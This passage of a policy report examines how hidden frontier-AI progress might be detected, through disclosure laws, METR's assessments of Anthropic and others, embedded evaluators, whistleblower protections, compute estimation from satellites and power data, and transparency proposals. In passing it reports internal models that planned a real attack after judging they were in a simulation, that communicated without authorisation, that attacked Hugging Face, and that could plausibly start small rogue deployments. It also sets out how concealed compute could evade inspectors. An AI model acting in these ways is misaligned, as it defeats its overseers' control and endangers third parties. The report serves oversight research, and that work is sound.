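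By Casar's account, Anthropic did acknowledge in the exchange that the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. He says it also disclosed that Mythos 5 had recognised that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Casar is a critic, and a company may have good security reasons for withholding logs. But Anthropic could choose which questions to answer, and the ones it left open included those that would have revealed the most about its internal models.

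OpenAI's disclosure may have achieved more than the letter did. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Casar saw no evidence that Anthropic's systems would otherwise have caught the incidents. This fits the finding by Kartik and colleagues that one party's disclosure can encourage another's.

OpenAI later reported that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May but that nobody had escalated it. Any deadline that begins when a company discovers an incident has this weakness, because the people who see the first signs may not recognise them. New York's deadline leaves less room for delay because it begins when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. But neither state would require a company to report how often its internal models escape, unless an escape met the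 narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can require companies to answer its questions and fine those that don't. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

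Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. Two exemptions are relevant. One covers AI built and used solely for scientific research, which Kwon and Casper think should not include using AI to speed up commercial model development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This is a stronger defence for an unreleased model than for one that Europeans could already use at the time of the test. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so this exemption may apply to some of them and not others. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether that describes a simulated test that reached the real internet by mistake.

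If the companies win this argument, developers will have a reason to classify internal use as testing whenever they can. A model could then do months of useful work before the Commission had any power to ask about it.

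## What outside assessors and insiders have revealed

Officials who rely on a developer's own summaries need someone who can check those summaries against what happens inside the company. Outside assessors can do this if the developer gives them access, and employees can do it if they are willing to risk their careers. In 2026, both groups publicly disclosed information about unreleased models that the companies had not published.

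### An inspection of four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report came closest to an inspection of the whole industry. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the models' unedited reasoning, and unpublished information from the companies. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished facts METR could use in a public report. They received a draft of that report for information a week before publication, but had no right to veto it.

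Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* adds that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. The public therefore learned roughly what internal models could do in early 2026, but not which company was ahead, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. This gave rivals less reason to try to catch up, but it also meant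 the public could not tell whether any one company had a hidden lead.

METR acknowledges other limits. A company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished facts, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR needs good relations with the companies, so it contested few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question.

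Letting companies withdraw silently creates a selection problem. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and withdrew, and a company with something to hide would have had the most reason to withdraw. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. In early December, its *Updates* page listed several reviews of single companies but no second industry-wide report.

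### Checking a company's own argument

An assessor can be useful even when no model is secret. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

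Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, an error that nobody could have found from the published summary alone. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration of AI research before full automation. A developer could miss or hide such an acceleration more easily than full automation itself.

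If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. METR could not have drawn on customers' experience of a model that stayed inside the company.

### Anthropic's pace in public and in private

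METR's next investigation dealt directly with secret acceleration. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's unpublished figures on model performance, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

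METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4.

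Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of it. The evidence mostly concerned tasks with clear answers, but some news coverage omitted this limitation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

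Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. In his view, adding recent internal models makes that reading untenable. It also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a difference of about ten weeks of progress a year at the old pace. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, but the internal models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a one-off.

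METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which was less reassuring than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

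The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt, which readers most needed to know about because a doubling is the warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. This is a clear case of non-disclosure, but it is weak evidence of concealment because Anthropic gave METR the private version and the difference became public even though the company had the right to redact it.

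Elsewhere, Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

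Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about relying on judgements of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection applies most strongly to judgements about danger. It applies less to whether a company has a stronger model or has doubled its pace on a named index, which are closer to things an auditor could check.

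### Who decides what an assessor sees

Employee-like access gives an assessor more freedom to investigate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced such access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

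Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would offer employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead set out four pilots with more limited terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers as saying that the programme fell far short of the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, if not about the value of the work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to "employee-like". The table compares these arrangements, with further details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

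| Assessor | Access and scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reward-based training run; METR sets its own priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
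| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire publishes findings as the work progresses, with the same rights for OpenAI |

Transluce's terms are the most relevant to hidden progress. Its staff will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will read only about released models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would help if managers were hiding a problem from the board but would not help rivals or the public. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

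Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI's employees, but they can't publish what they learn this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was important.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but doubts that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than oversight. All the pilots focus on how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. None is meant to measure how fast the company is moving, as METR set out to do at Anthropic, so the pilots would do little to verify a pacing agreement.

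One argument for limiting assessors' access is that each assessor gives thieves another place to look for a developer's secrets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Finding a model the company left out

A developer could welcome assessors and still not tell them about its best model. Giving assessors access like an employee's reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a company can restrict a model to a few leaders and hide it from ordinary employees too.

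An assessor could look for gaps in a developer's records. Suppose the developer lists three internal models and its research computers used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, but the logs for those models and all known experiments account for only 80 million. The missing 20 million might have trained a fourth model, or they might reflect failed experiments and careless bookkeeping. The assessor could then ask for the remaining logs and interview people from several teams separately. Training data can also provide a clue, since a model-generated dataset that none of the listed models produced could have come from an unlisted one.

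Later events can expose an omission too. If a developer told an assessor in March that model A was its strongest, and in June released a much stronger model B that had finished training in February, the assessor would know it had been misled. Models that the developer never releases or describes would stay hidden. If executives signed a statement that the list was complete, omitting a model would at least require a lie, which more people inside the company might refuse to tell.

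Weapons inspectors in Iraq needed other countries' intelligence to know where to look, and AI assessors may similarly need a tip from an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's procedures and controls can matter as much as the model itself. Employees know those procedures better than outside assessors do.

The speed of outside checks also matters. METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published twelve weeks later, on 5 November. That is shorter than the lag of almost six months at which secret racing became advantageous in the invented example with hidden AI tools, but an agreement would need continuous checks of this kind.

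### What employees can safely report

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report, and Altman apologised. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators. In August 2024 a US senator demanded records from Altman, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the letter.

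In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. They wanted anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and no retaliation against people who went public after those channels had failed.

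OpenAI has broadened its policy on reporting AI safety concerns. The October 2024 version described them as violations of the law, regulations or company policy (OpenAI, 2024). A later version treats them as a separate category, and OpenAI now encourages staff to report anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to society. An employee who considers a secret acceleration dangerous but legal can therefore report it, though the report still goes to the company. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and its policy forbids retaliation and affirms the right to contact government agencies.

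California's SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's AI provisions or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer who helped to train a hidden model but has no safety role would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, and keeping a model secret is not in itself illegal. SB 53 does not list journalists among those who can receive protected reports, and it does not cover embedded assessors because they are not employees.

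The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for them in November 2025. The directive also covers contractors and former workers, and it can protect people who go public, for instance when officials have failed to act in time. But if the Act's research exemption applies to a company's internal models, an employee may have no breach to report.

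AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders, warns that existing whistleblower laws may not cover some safety concerns, especially outside California. As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act aimed to fill much of that gap by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law.

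Legal protection helps only employees who are willing to use it. AIWI advises them to find out, before reporting, how the company treated earlier critics and whether the people who would judge the report are independent of management. Staff also have to recognise that something is worth reporting. The OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May had reporting channels, but nobody escalated it.

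### Why people may disbelieve a true warning

Employees told Axios in November that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones. Such claims are hard to trust because a company that wanted to impress investors might be glad to have its staff make them. Employees who own shares also benefit from excitement about their company, whatever their motives for speaking. Their audience can't examine the models and has heard exaggerated claims about AI before.

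Insiders can also be sincerely wrong. METR criticised Anthropic's survey partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

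Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has secretly doubled its pace, and then an employee says that it has. If employees would say this 60% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the official should raise the estimate only to 33%. A second warning from the same team might add little, because colleagues share impressions and make the same mistakes. But if the first employee also supplies dated test results that are 20 times as likely to exist with a real acceleration as without one, the estimate rises to 91%. The figures are invented, but they show why records can persuade people when testimony doesn't.

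The most useful records would be ones that somebody else could check, such as dated training logs, scores that an assessor could reproduce on the same model, or internal messages that their recipients could confirm. A warning is also more credible if the person loses something by giving it. Somebody who gives up valuable shares to speak is unlikely to be advertising the company, though they could be sincere and still be wrong.

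The reaction to METR's November assessment shows how much it matters who reports rapid progress. Mowshowitz notes that insiders had been saying loudly for months that their private information pointed to rapid progress, yet the result surprised many people, including METR's own team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR persuaded people with numbers and a reputation for independence, even though readers could not see most of its best evidence.

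Such trust has limits when a company is about to sell shares, and the assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Fast progress could both alarm regulators and attract investors. Mowshowitz supports Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials compare the redacted evidence with METR's conclusions and the employees' warnings.

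## Physical traces and proposals for making progress visible

Assessors need a developer's permission to examine its models, but anyone can try to estimate how much computing power the developer has. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, use enormous amounts of electricity and contain chips that few companies can make. Outsiders can use these estimates to narrow down what a developer could be doing in secret, but can seldom tell from them how it is using its computing power.

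### Measuring computing power from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Chillers large enough for an AI data centre are hard to hide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The group looks for chillers in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

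Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns an image into a number. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and fans, and calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an estimate from seven cooling towers with two fans each gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

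Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. Analysts once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and Epoch's method gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside.

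Power supplies offer a second measure. Developers normally need air-quality permits for diesel backup generators, and the permits list each generator's capacity. Outsiders also get plenty of warning about the largest sites, since those that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power.

The number of chips made limits how many anyone could hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

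Company accounts also limit estimates of how much computing power a company could have, because computing power is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A company that had spent $13 billion on servers and networks could have about half a gigawatt. This method works less well for some of the most important developers. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so these developers' accounts would mainly show rent payments.

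### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI used several of these methods to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The group bought high-resolution satellite images of the site's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The analysts excluded the northern zone because it had so few cooling towers that its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the other zones, four apparently finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

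The analysts then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicate moving blades. The analysts concluded that three buildings were running and that the fourth would open by December.

No image showed which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that the working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. To compare these with American chips, they converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Counting each 910C as about 0.76 of an H100, they estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

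That range is unsurprisingly wider than the group's usual error for power, because analysts must also guess what is in the racks. Some racks are probably empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. This seems to be why its projection is only 216 megawatts once all four buildings are running, since 76% of 286 is 217.

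Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the confidence interval. The estimate is accurate enough to show that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2, but too rough to rank it against Chinese sites of similar size.

It would also be hard to notice that a site like Horinger was missing from a national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two national estimates. The first adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, which involves a lot of guesswork, estimates that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million. The difference between them is larger than all the computing power then working at Horinger.

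### Why size does not reveal use

If Horinger's working chips, converted to H100-equivalents, ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed for ordinary 16-bit training, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. That is the amount of training that brings a model under California's and New York's laws. The cooling towers would look much the same if the chips were used to answer customers' questions for those five weeks instead.

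Outsiders may not even know who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and names Google as the owner, but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. When a developer rents from a cloud company, the contract often keeps secret how much of a particular site it rents. ChinaTalk's article on chip supply argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a scheme that makes suppliers identify their customers.

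This is a serious weakness for a pacing agreement, because the cheating company in Dean and Larsen's example would need no extra chips or buildings. Remote estimates are also too imprecise to check a declaration closely. If a developer with 1,000 megawatts declared only 800, the difference would be well within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, although declaring 400 would probably attract attention.

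Electricity meters could reveal more than satellite images. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites research showing that training and inference (running a finished model) produce different patterns in a data centre's power use, so someone with detailed meter readings might notice an undeclared training run. But AI agents doing research also spend much of their time on inference, as chatbots serving customers do. Meter readings alone might therefore miss a lab secretly using agents to speed up its research, which is the kind of acceleration that matters most.

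### Would anyone find a secret data centre?

A developer can hide research inside a data centre that everyone knows about. Even under an international agreement, a government or company might keep some of its chips at a secret site. Outsiders' chances of finding the site depend mainly on its size, the owner's efforts to disguise it and the inspectors' powers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which each use roughly 10 megawatts. Their evidence comes from a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on one analysis, but there is a plausible physical reason for it. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and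 one a hundredth of that size fits inside a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The working part of Horinger is within that range. Better algorithms would also help a secret project. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate Stix and colleagues used, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years.

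Satellites are of little use if a developer divides its chips among many small sites. In distributed training, each group of chips, or "island", trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall examined islands as small as 16 H100 chips. Each would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use much less power at night. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load, so an island with its own meter would stand out.

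Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

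An island behind a larger customer's meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes that its host must use at least five times as much power, because the extra load would otherwise be noticeable. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. If they inspect a randomly chosen fraction f of them and the project has k islands at different hosts, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

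Inspecting 1% of the hosts would find a project with one island only 1% of the time, but a project with 300 islands 95% of the time. Dividing a project into more islands therefore gives inspectors more chances to find it, even though each island is less noticeable. Larger islands are harder to hide. A training run of 10²⁷ operations at one site would need about 20,000 H100s for two years, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal them. Parshall finds that in many cases the number of inspections needed would be comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US agency OSHA carries out each year.

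These results assume access to American electricity data and exclude sites that generate their own power. That exclusion matters because a government might power a large data centre without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. People involved could still reveal the project. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records as well as inspections, and points out that an extremely scattered project would probably need many accomplices.

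MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, is more confident. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that a distributed project could stay secret under that agreement. Inspectors who found one of the project's sites might be able to trace its connections to the others. This conclusion depends on powers that inspectors do not have today. The team behind AI 2040, a plan that would allow some frontier development under an international deal, is less sure. In *Additional research for Plan A*, its members say they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

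### Sharing internal models with rivals

Physical traces rarely show how a developer uses its chips, so several proposals would make developers reveal their models or research. Under a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency, once a developer deployed a model internally, it would also have to let researchers at rival developers use that model.

The proposal is meant to make secret research tools less valuable. If Google DeepMind were ahead in scientific AI while Anthropic had a better coding model, Anthropic could use that model to build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's. Under the proposal, DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model and combine it with their own scientific data. Each company would then have less reason to pay for a breakthrough in automated research and more reason to wait for another company to pay for it.

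A hypothetical example shows when this would work. Suppose a new research model would cost $5 billion to develop, earn $3 billion from customers, and give its developer a lead worth $8 billion. Today the developer would build it. If sharing the model removed the lead, the developer would lose $2 billion and should not build it. But if customers would pay $6 billion, the developer would build it even without the lead, and every rival would get a better research tool.

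The main objection to the proposal, which its author concedes, is that it would probably speed up AI progress as a whole in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. A larger group of strong competitors would also find it harder to agree on a slowdown. Bostrom's worry about openness applies too, because a leader with a smaller head start has less time for safety work. But the rule would almost eliminate the deployment lag between rivals, and Fudenberg and Koh found that a shorter lag makes pacing easier to sustain.

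Rivals could also test a model for dangers that its maker had missed. OpenAI's agents were using an internal model when they attacked Hugging Face, and according to the proposal, outside researchers might have found the problem if they had been able to use that model. But those researchers could also use the model's answers to train their own models through distillation. A developer might respond by charging very high prices or providing a weakened version. Rivals would have nothing to compare the weakened version with, but employees who knew about it could expose it.

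Such a rule could begin in the United States without an international deal, but Chinese developers could then keep automating research privately while American companies gave up some of their lead. The proposal's author thinks a later agreement with China would be comparatively easy to verify, because inspectors would only have to check that each internal model was available to foreign rivals. But inspectors would also have to know that the model existed, which is harder and is a problem embedded assessors already face.

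### Publishing nearly all AI research

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, goes much further in *AI 2040*. It recommends Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. The group's preferred version includes "total research transparency", under which the public could see almost all code, algorithms and experiments.

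The plan separates data centres by use. *Inference data centres* run approved models for customers and cannot train new ones. All training and experiments take place in *research data centres*, where American and Chinese monitors make sure companies record their work. AI systems that do AI research must run there too. Outsiders could inspect the records and buy computing time to run their own experiments on the latest models.

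The plan would keep model weights, some training data and a small amount of other sensitive information in a database that no person could view directly. To make theft harder, the research data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left. At that speed, a thief who had the whole connection could still steal one terabyte of model weights in less than 12 days. The public copy is therefore an important part of the protection, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research.

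Publication would remove much of the commercial reward for secret methods because competitors could soon use them, though companies might still invent them. Publication would also let many more people check for violations, including researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a reason to complain.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, explains why such access would help. For that report, METR had to tie every question to a particular risk and could not just ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

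The same employee acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A secret project could also read the published research. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic advances would reach secret projects under total transparency. Its guesses are 47% if auditors worked inside secure research centres and released edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside and could send nothing out. Its members say they are not security experts.

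The group still prefers publication because it considers badly informed regulation more dangerous than secret projects. That judgement depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips. If inspectors could miss 100,000 H100-equivalents, as Koopmanschap and Barten fear, publication might give a cheating government the ideas it needed to use them. The plan also proposes limiting the discovery of new algorithms, which would reduce this danger by leaving less to copy.

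### Telling officials and defenders first

Coordinated confidential disclosure requires much less of developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes that developers, or anyone else who finds a dangerous capability, report it to a central coordinator. "Dual-use" capabilities are those that can help or harm. The coordinator would pass important reports to the government agencies and private defenders best placed to respond. Software companies already handle security flaws similarly, by preparing a fix before the public learns about the flaw.

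Reporting Claude Mythos Preview on the day widespread staff use began would have given defenders up to six weeks to prepare before Anthropic's announcement. Some government bodies tested the model during that time, so the gain might have been smaller. A formal reporting system would matter more with a developer less willing to contact officials on its own.

Rivals would learn little unless a report leaked, so this approach avoids much of the rush to catch up that public warnings can trigger. It also has a narrower purpose than the other proposals. Defenders need to know that a model can break into computers, but not how much it has accelerated its developer's research. A company could report every such danger and still conceal how fast its research was advancing, unless the rules counted a large acceleration as a dangerous capability.

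Even then, the coordinator could act only on what people reported. An overconfident developer might dismiss a worrying result, and one that feared intervention might avoid testing for the danger. Independent tests and protection for employees would help, as they would for the confidential summaries that state laws already require.

### Comparing the proposals

| | Internal model transparency | Total research transparency | Coordinated confidential disclosure |
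|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes visible | What internal models can do | Nearly all research, including its pace | Dangerous capabilities |
| To whom | Researchers at rival developers, and possibly trusted assessors | Everyone | Officials and selected defenders |
| How others might notice cheating | Employees' reports or inspections; results that the shared models cannot explain | Public records and government monitors; searches for secret data centres | Employees' reports, independent tests or a later incident |
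| International deal | Not needed to begin, but needed to cover China | Needed | Not needed |
| What rivals or thieves gain | Use of the best research tools, and answers for training their own models | Most algorithms, but not model weights | Little, unless reports leak |

Coordinated confidential disclosure would be the easiest to introduce and would do the least to slow a race. Total research transparency would give the best view of a secret acceleration, but only if governments had already reached the kind of agreement that secrecy makes difficult. Internal model transparency would show rivals what a developer's research tools can do. The public might learn nothing, and the rivals would have reason to use this information to catch up.

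Each proposal would also need a way to find what a developer had left out. Internal model transparency fails if a company gives a powerful model only to a few executives and doesn't count that as internal deployment. A developer can omit a capability from a confidential report, and public research records would not cover a secret data centre. Estimates of chips and electricity could reveal a large amount of undeclared computing power, but probably not one undeclared model running on a small share of the chips in a known data centre.
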